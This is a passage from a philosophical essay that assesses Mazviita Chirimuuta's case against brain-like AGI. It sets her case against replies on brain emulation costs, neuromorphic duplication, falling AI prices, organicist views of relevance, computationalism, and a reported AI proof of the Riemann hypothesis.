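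The resources needed to simulate molecules matter only if a machine has to simulate them. Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists have not settled how much detail they can leave out, and in a footnote she cites a result that complicates her argument. Arkhipov and colleagues (2018) compared models of a circuit in the visual cortex and found that an extremely simplified one did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. A result from one circuit doesn't show that learning or emotion could be simplified in the same way, but it does suggest that a detail can be part of how a circuit works without being needed to reproduce what the circuit does.

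Some researchers already treat emulating a whole brain as an engineering project. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping the connections of a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, and a wiring map omits most of the chemistry that Cao describes. These figures support Chirimuuta's argument for now, but most of the money would go to human checking, and that cost could fall a long way if software did the checking instead.

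Tim Scarfe, host of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, raised a different objection with Chirimuuta in January 2026. Engineers can delete 90 percent of the connections in some trained networks, and the networks still work. MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Do neural networks really need to be so big* describes a 2019 finding that engineers could have removed the same connections before or early in training without harming the network's ability to learn. Scarfe suggested that biology might be similar. Evolution produced a lot of complexity on the way to the brain, but perhaps an engineer could now remove it and keep a computational core. According to *The Brain Isn't a Computer, and That Matters More Than You Think* (2026), a summary of the interview, Chirimuuta replied that brains run on roughly 20 watts, and that evolution would have pruned the biology long ago if it were unnecessary.

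Her reply shows at most that the biology does something useful, which might be repairing cells or fighting infection. In the 2026 paper she denies that such maintenance is clearly separate from cognition, since evolution had no reason to separate them. A simpler answer to Scarfe is that pruning removes surplus parts of one kind and leaves a smaller network of the same kinds of units and connections. Its success is no evidence that engineers could remove a whole kind of part, such as chemical signalling.

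### Simulating and duplicating

Johannes Brinz, a philosopher at Osnabrück University, explores options between digital machines and living tissue in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (*Synthese*, 2026). On his account, a system simulates something if its states match those of a mathematical model of the thing. To duplicate it, the system must also have the physical properties that the model describes and change through the same causal processes. A program that marks squares on a grid as burning or unburned can simulate a forest fire. A board of matches, arranged so that each lights its neighbours, duplicates the fire in the respects that this simple model covers, because heat actually spreads from one match to the next.

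By this standard an ordinary computer only simulates a neural network. It usually stores a unit's activation as a pattern of 32 charged or uncharged capacitors, and the total charge doesn't double when the activation does. Some neuromorphic chips store the strength of each connection in a memristor, a component whose conductivity changes with the current through it. Its resistance changes by the same proportion as the connection's strength. Brinz thinks such chips could duplicate neural computations on a small scale.

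Duplicating the brain's biology would take much more. Brinz derives six criteria from one large brain model. They include huge numbers of spiking parts, ion transport, and synapses that respond to dopamine and enzymes. Engineers have met most of these criteria separately, and one team joined an artificial synapse to living dopamine cells, but no machine comes close to meeting all six.

Brinz suggests that many cognitive abilities may need only the computations. Chirimuuta could object that the simple models he has in mind leave out the chemistry. Brinz's framework can't settle this, because whether something counts as a duplicate depends on the model chosen. But it does weaken the inference that if digital hardware can't produce a cognitive ability, only living cells can. If brains are efficient because they exploit the physics of their material, a chip that exploits the physics of memristors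 might gain some of the same advantage. Chirimuuta herself leaves open whether analogue or quantum computers could come closer than digital ones.

### The falling price of AI

Chirimuuta's paper opens with the "increasingly prohibitive" energy use of large networks. Yet Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats one of the report's examples. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question, and by mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score at 0.04 cents a question. Estimates vary with the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites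 yearly falls of about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another.

At 13-fold a year, a 118,000-fold gap would close in about four and a half years. This is a reason not to base a claim about feasibility on today's ratio. It is not a forecast, because the 13-fold rate is for price, not energy, and the gap was never a like-for-like comparison.

The trend is weaker evidence against the claim about molecules. Engineers have made it cheaper to reach a given score, but not by simulating the brain's chemistry. A molecular simulation would benefit mainly from cheaper computing power. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that the price of thought is falling six times faster than the price of computing power. Developers are also spending more in total, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch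 AI.

### An alien form of cognition

Chirimuuta's argument is consistent with neural networks continuing to improve. She allows that they may come to have, or may already have, an "alien form of information processing" that people might wish to call cognition or intelligence. She denies only that it captures the essence of human intelligence, or of biological intelligence more generally.

Her definition of human-like AGI narrows the conclusion further. It covers AI that achieves the integrated human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's supposed algorithms on digital hardware, so a language model that matched every human ability by other methods would not be a counterexample. The definition fits the view of her stated opponents, who expect ever larger networks to become human-like because they will match the brain's complexity, but not the view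 of someone who expects AGI simply because networks keep getting better at what people ask of them.

The resource argument itself has no premise about consciousness or understanding, which enter through this definition. If the argument succeeds, it shows that a digital machine could not do everything a brain does without using an impractical amount of resources, but a machine with an alien mind might still understand what it reads. Chirimuuta's case that language models do not understand rests instead on what a living thing has at stake.

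## Language models, agency and understanding: lectures, interviews and replies, 2025 to 2026

Chirimuuta has made this case mostly in talks and interviews. The University of Edinburgh (2024) reports that by October 2024 she had spoken twice at the festival HowTheLightGetsIn to cast doubt on the prospects for AGI. She gave her Lakatos Award lecture, "Apocalyptic Technology: AI and the Limits of Science" (LSE, *Lakatos Award Lecture 2025*, 2025), on 28 November 2025. Her 2026 lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy shares the first half of that title. She uses "apocalyptic" in its original sense of revealing something hidden. In the 2026 lecture, she argues that deep learning reveals that scientists have taken it on faith that nature is simple enough for people to understand.

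Chirimuuta thinks a similar faith makes it easy to believe in machine minds. In *Abstraction & Idealization* (2026), Scarfe's January interview with her for Machine Learning Street Talk, she says she is not so much arguing that AI is impossible as asking "why does it seem so possible, so inevitable to people?"

### Plato's forms and Chollet's kaleidoscope

She means the belief that a simple, mathematical order lies beneath the messy world we see and is more real than it. Plato held a version of this belief. He thought true reality consisted of perfect, unchanging forms, such as the circle geometers reason about, rather than imperfect, temporary things like a circle drawn in sand. In the seventeenth century, Galileo described the universe as a book in the language of mathematics. In the Royal Institute lecture, Chirimuuta stresses that Galileo had a theological reason to trust mathematics.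 He believed God had put it into the plan of the world and had given people minds able to grasp it. She argues that later scientists dropped the theology but still expected the universe to make sense to us. If our minds evolved to help us survive, we have no obvious reason to expect that.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposes the kaleidoscope hypothesis. A kaleidoscope turns a few bits of coloured glass into endless patterns. Chollet suggests that the world's complexity likewise comes from simple rules combined in many ways, and that AI researchers need to work out those rules from it. Chirimuuta told Scarfe that her reaction to hearing Chollet explain this was "that's Plato".

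According to this belief, the mathematical description of the brain is essential and the cells are a detail, so an engineer with the right mathematics could implement that description on silicon and lose nothing that matters. Chirimuuta adds that psychology and the life sciences have grown more mechanistic, and if a mind is just a mechanism in an animal, people will ask why engineers couldn't put the same mechanism in a machine. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why Every Brain Metaphor in History Has Been Wrong*, she suggests that the apparent inevitability of AGI may be a "cultural historical illusion".

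A more modest opponent could claim, without appealing to Plato, only that the world contains regular patterns that noise sometimes hides. Chirimuuta largely accepts this, but she points out that scientists decide what to treat as noise, and that variation that doesn't interest an experimenter could matter a great deal to the animal.

Finding where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false. The diagnosis also fits Chollet better than it fits the developers of language models. Those developers made progress by giving up the search for simple rules of language and letting very large networks learn patterns from text, much as laboratories gave up the linear hypothesis when they switched to deep networks. Someone who thinks the mind is hopelessly messy can still expect a big enough network to reproduce it. That expectation doesn't require Platonism, only the assumption that a network can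 learn the part of the mess that matters.

### Language without a body

A simpler reason many people believe in machine minds is that a chatbot talks as a thinking person would. Chirimuuta compares this reasoning with behaviourism, the school of psychology that recorded only the mind's inputs and outputs. She told Scarfe that the method is fine in some contexts. But she thinks it is "much too quick" to conclude from similar inputs and outputs that a person and a machine do not differ in any relevant way, because that ignores our access to our own thoughts.

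Later in the interview, Chirimuuta explained why she doubted that language models understand. According to *The Brain Isn't a Computer, and That Matters More Than You Think*, she argued that human language is bound up with perceiving and acting, and that the concepts we form through language shape perception in turn. The word "heavy", for instance, is tied to the feel of a suitcase and the way one braces to lift it. She found it implausible that engineers could separate language from perception and action, reproduce it in a model without a body, and get the kind of understanding people have.

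This argument is about the human kind of understanding, and it allows that such understanding can come in degrees. People blind from birth can learn from conversation that orange is closer to red than to blue and use that knowledge correctly, although they lack something a sighted person has. They have bodies and other senses, so they are a poor comparison for a system trained on text alone, but they do show that understanding a word isn't all or nothing.

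When Scarfe asked about robots, Chirimuuta agreed that a body would be a step in the right direction, but said that a robot would still lack what gives things meaning for an organism. A living thing's situation is always a problem for it, because it has to meet challenges from its surroundings to stay alive. A robot would need some counterpart to this precariousness before we could sensibly talk about it understanding anything.

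She also accepted Scarfe's suggestion that agents are unusually free of their immediate surroundings. A billiard ball responds only to what touches it, but something that happened in childhood can affect a person as much as anything in the room. Chirimuuta thought this sensitivity to distant things might help to separate cognitive systems from merely physical ones. But it is a poor way to exclude language models, because a chatbot's answer can depend on a book written a century ago. The book affects the answer only through the model's current weights, just as a childhood event affects a person only through the current state of their brain.

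Chirimuuta returned to the question of where cognition begins in November 2026, on the podcast Many Minds. Cooperrider's *Why the brain is not a computer* (2026) lists "the lower bounds of cognition" among the topics and links to Chirimuuta's 2026 paper "A mark of the noncognitive". A mark of the noncognitive would be a feature whose presence shows that a system is not cognitive. Philosophers have more often looked for a mark of the cognitive, a feature that all cognitive systems share. If language models had a mark of the noncognitive, Chirimuuta would have evidence against AI minds, which her argument about idealization could not provide.

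### Goals of one's own

The idea that living things have something at stake comes from a school of theoretical biology. Chirimuuta calls its members organicists and describes their theory in the Royal Institute lecture. Their argument about AI goes roughly like this:

1. A living thing produces and maintains itself. Even a bacterium keeps up a membrane that divides it from its surroundings.
2. It can fail at this and die, so some things are good for it and others are bad.
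3. Its needs therefore settle which of the countless facts around it are worth registering.
4. An AI system has no such needs, so people have to settle for it what is relevant.

In the philosophy of AI, the frame problem is the task of telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Someone making tea ignores the colour of the kettle, the date and the noise of traffic, but notices at once if the kitchen smells of gas. No one could list in advance everything that might matter. Organicists think living things can tell what is relevant because they care about staying alive, whereas AI seems to do so only because engineers have built human wants into it. They conclude that machines without life will not be conscious or genuinely intelligent.

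Chirimuuta reports this argument without fully endorsing it. She says she is not trying to adjudicate between the organicists and the opponents she calls accelerationists, who liken organisms to machines and intelligence to computation. She also criticises the organicists because their models usually describe a single cell looking after itself, although biologists now emphasise symbiosis and cooperation. She finds it unclear how such a theory could explain shared norms or concern for others. People are also rather bad at the self-government that the theory treats as a basic function of life. She cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen on "value capture", the way people drift from the values they meant to pursue.

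During questions afterwards, an audience member asked whether systems of many AI agents might develop agency of their own. Chirimuuta called the word "agency" in this context "a good marketing ploy". She said that the human programmer is the agent and that she saw no good reason to credit the software with autonomy in the biological sense. She granted that such systems do things their designers never planned, but replied that many complex systems are unpredictable and that this does not make biology and AI the same.

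Her denial is easy to accept, since no current AI system builds and maintains itself as a cell does. But it implies that such a system cannot think only if thinking requires biological autonomy. She declined to judge that premise in the lecture, although her remarks to Scarfe about precariousness come close to endorsing it.

Another exchange from the same evening seems to weaken step 4. A questioner pointed out that farmers breed chickens to suit human needs. Chirimuuta answered that on the organicist theory a chicken is still autonomous, whatever brought it into being. So having goals shaped by outsiders cannot disqualify a system. The difference between the chicken and the AI system must be that the chicken keeps itself alive, and the organicists still need to explain why a system must do that to judge what is relevant.

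*Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* makes a related objection to theories that equate mind with life, though it does not address Chirimuuta. It argues that a strong reading of these theories makes artificial cognition impossible simply because machines have the wrong biology. It also discusses a more neutral approach that ranks kinds of agency from bacteria up to people and leaves roboticists the task of building agency directly into perception and movement.

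### Levin's charge of arrogance

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who engineers new forms of living tissue, accuses organicists of lacking humility towards robots, software and language models. Chirimuuta quotes the charge in her lecture and replies that one could as easily accuse Levin's side of conceit, for assuming that human engineers can equal what evolution took aeons to make. In her view, each side is humble about one thing and conceited about another, and the difference reflects a choice of values. That seems a fair answer to the accusation, but it doesn't settle whether a machine can think, since that doesn't depend on how humble either side is.

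Levin makes a better argument in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, an essay aimed at the general view that organisms are not machines rather than at Chirimuuta. He complains that people who hold this view rarely specify whether they mean twentieth-century machinery, today's devices, or anything engineers could ever build. They also have trouble with mixed cases, such as a "hybrot", a robot controlled by living neurons. He places living and non-living systems on one spectrum and holds that only experiments can show what each can do.

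This complaint applies less to Chirimuuta than to most, because her argument about energy concerns digital hardware and leaves room for synthetic biology. But she divides biologists into two camps, and Levin doesn't fit well into either. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (2025), Levin and Watson find the mechanist and computationalist frameworks inadequate, along with the sharp contrast between machine and mind. Levin also told the interview site Thought Economics that he dislikes the distinction between living and non-living. He seems more interested in finding some of the abilities of organisms in unexpected places than in reducing organisms to machines.

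### Mind as software

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach defends the opposite extreme from the organicists. In the special edition of Machine Learning Street Talk, he claims that software is literally spirit. A statement on his IAI speaker's page, *Joscha Bach*, reads: "A physical system cannot be conscious. Only a simulation can be conscious." Bach thinks that the brain's cells have no experiences, but that the brain simulates a self, and this simulated self is conscious. If so, a computer that simulated the right kind of self would be conscious in the same sense as a person.

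Bach and Chirimuuta debated each other in "The AI enigma", which IAI's *AI is a marketing trick* recommends to its readers, but these statements are his general position and not a reply to her. In remarks to Scarfe that amount to an answer, she said that computation is a mathematical formalism and so cannot cause anything, whereas physical systems can. She also invoked an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a stone passes through four temperatures in an afternoon, and a program passes through four states. Anyone can pair each temperature with a state, in order, and claim that the stone has run the program. If that were all it took to compute, everything would compute, and computing would not be special to brains.

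A defender of Bach could reply that this pairing is a cheat, because someone drew it up afterwards and it leaves out what the stone would have done with a different input. A calculator that shows 4 for 2 + 2 would have shown 5 for 2 + 3, because of how its parts are connected. A running program is a physical process with effects, even if the mathematics that describes it has none. This reply answers Putnam's argument for ordinary computers. Chirimuuta and Sprevak disagreed about whether a brain is organised in the same way.

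A viewer of the special edition, which draws on her book, offered a different defence in the comments. The viewer argued that the telegraph and the telephone switchboard, two earlier metaphors for the brain, were themselves systems for handling information, so computation generalises them and is not just the latest fashion. The viewer added that computational methods keep succeeding where people predicted they would fail, in chess, Go, language and proof. That record is good evidence that there are general principles for doing those tasks, but weaker evidence that people use the same ones.

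### Shared principles, and what they would explain

In an article of August 2026, the philosopher Chandra Sripada suggested that language models and people may have converged on some of the same principles of intelligent cognition. The pseudonymous neuroscience blogger Neuroskeptic quotes the article in the post *AI and Human Self-Understanding* (2026) and agrees that AI may offer a way to understand the human mind. Neither writer replies to Chirimuuta in the post, but if they are right, her objection that modellers built the resemblance into their networks would be somewhat weaker. Networks and brains might have arrived at similar methods because the methods work, just as octopuses and humans separately evolved camera-like eyes because a lens is a good way to form an image.

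Neuroskeptic contrasts modern models with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that kept conversations going largely by repeating people's words back to them with small changes. Learning how ELIZA worked was disappointing, but Neuroskeptic says that researchers who look inside modern models find as much complexity as the behaviour suggests. This counts against dismissing the models as a trick, but it does not show that their complexity resembles ours, and Sripada says only that the principles "may" be the same. To show that they are, researchers would need to name a principle and find it at work in both the models and us, which is the standard that Colaço and colleagues set for models of vision.

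Even a shared principle of intelligence might leave consciousness unexplained. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, says intelligence is mainly about doing things, such as solving a crossword or assembling furniture, while consciousness is about being, such as what it is like to taste coffee. Seth accepts that AI is arguably already intelligent in some ways, but he doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, which he thinks is more likely a property of life. Philosophers call this view biological naturalism.

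One of Seth's arguments shows why the two claims need different evidence. An algorithm fixes only the order of its steps, so it is the same algorithm whether a microsecond or a million years passes between them. Experience, however, flows continuously, and living things have to resist decay at every moment. If Seth is right, this is a reason to doubt that running an algorithm could produce experience, but not a reason to doubt the algorithm's answers, since a chess program paused for a year will still find the same move.

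Understanding doesn't fit neatly into either doing or being. By the standard Chirimuuta used in 2020, scientists understand a theory if they can see roughly what follows from it without calculating. Seth's argument gives no reason to think a system without experience would lack this ability. Understanding what someone means by "toothache" may be different, if it requires having felt pain. Chirimuuta's definition of human-like AGI includes both consciousness and understanding, so it doesn't distinguish a machine that understands a proof but isn't conscious from one that understands nothing.

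### An induction machine and the Riemann hypothesis

At the Royal Institute, Chirimuuta described AI as "a very impressive induction machine". It uses data about the past to predict the future, so it will fail where the future differs from the past. She meant the description partly as praise, because AI finds patterns among far more quantities than people can follow. People can see how two or three quantities are related but lose track as the number approaches ten.

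In November 2026 an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, and it controls how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. If P(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a standard smooth estimate of that number, then the hypothesis implies that

|P(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x ÷ 8π

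for every x from 2,657 upwards. Up to a million there are 78,498 primes. The estimate is about 78,628, which is 130 too high, and the formula allows an error of up to about 550.

Induction alone could not have settled this. Computers had checked trillions of the zeros and found every one where Riemann expected, but no number of checked cases rules out an exception. Patterns in the primes are known to fail in this way. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order of li(x) and P(x) reverses infinitely often, although li(x) is larger in every case that anyone has computed, and a forecaster relying only on those cases would bet that it always is.

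So "induction machine" may describe how a system learns, but it is misleading about what the system can then do. Training on past examples can evidently produce an ability to construct arguments that nobody has made before. The proof does not refute Chirimuuta's warning about change, however. Mathematics is about the most favourable subject for an induction machine because its truths stay the same, and she was talking about a changing world, especially the living world.

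The result is harder to reconcile with the organicist account of relevance. People chose the problem, so the goal came from outside the AI. But a proof allows an enormous number of possible steps, nearly all of them useless, and the AI found steps that worked without being alive or wanting anything in the biological sense. It seems that a system can work out what is relevant to a goal without having a life that makes the goal matter to it. An organicist could still say that a proof is a well-defined problem with fixed rules, unlike an everyday situation such as being in a kitchen that may smell of gas.

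Neuroskeptic thinks the proof shows that a machine can inspire awe without being metaphysically mysterious. Such a machine's work can also be hard to follow. According to a Smithsonian article that Neuroskeptic links to, the proof is 17 million lines long, which would take about 197 days to read at one line a second without sleep. Chirimuuta's worry that science may gain answers and lose understanding therefore applies to mathematics too, at least until someone finds a shorter proof.

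We can learn much less from the proof about what kind of mind, if any, produced it. *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* argues that matching people's behaviour on benchmarks cannot show that a machine is human-like, any more than a reflection's likeness to an object makes it the object. That goes too far if it means that behaviour is never evidence, since we rely on behaviour to judge other people's understanding. But a proof is especially weak evidence of the kind of mind involved. In the Many Minds interview, Cooperrider and Chirimuuta discussed whether consciousness is more like chess or more like soccer. A computer can play chess by simulating a game, but it can't move a ball by simulating a soccer match. Proof is like chess in this respect, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a person, a machine or a lucky accident produced it. To learn whether the AI reasoned as mathematicians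 do, researchers would have to study how it found the proof.
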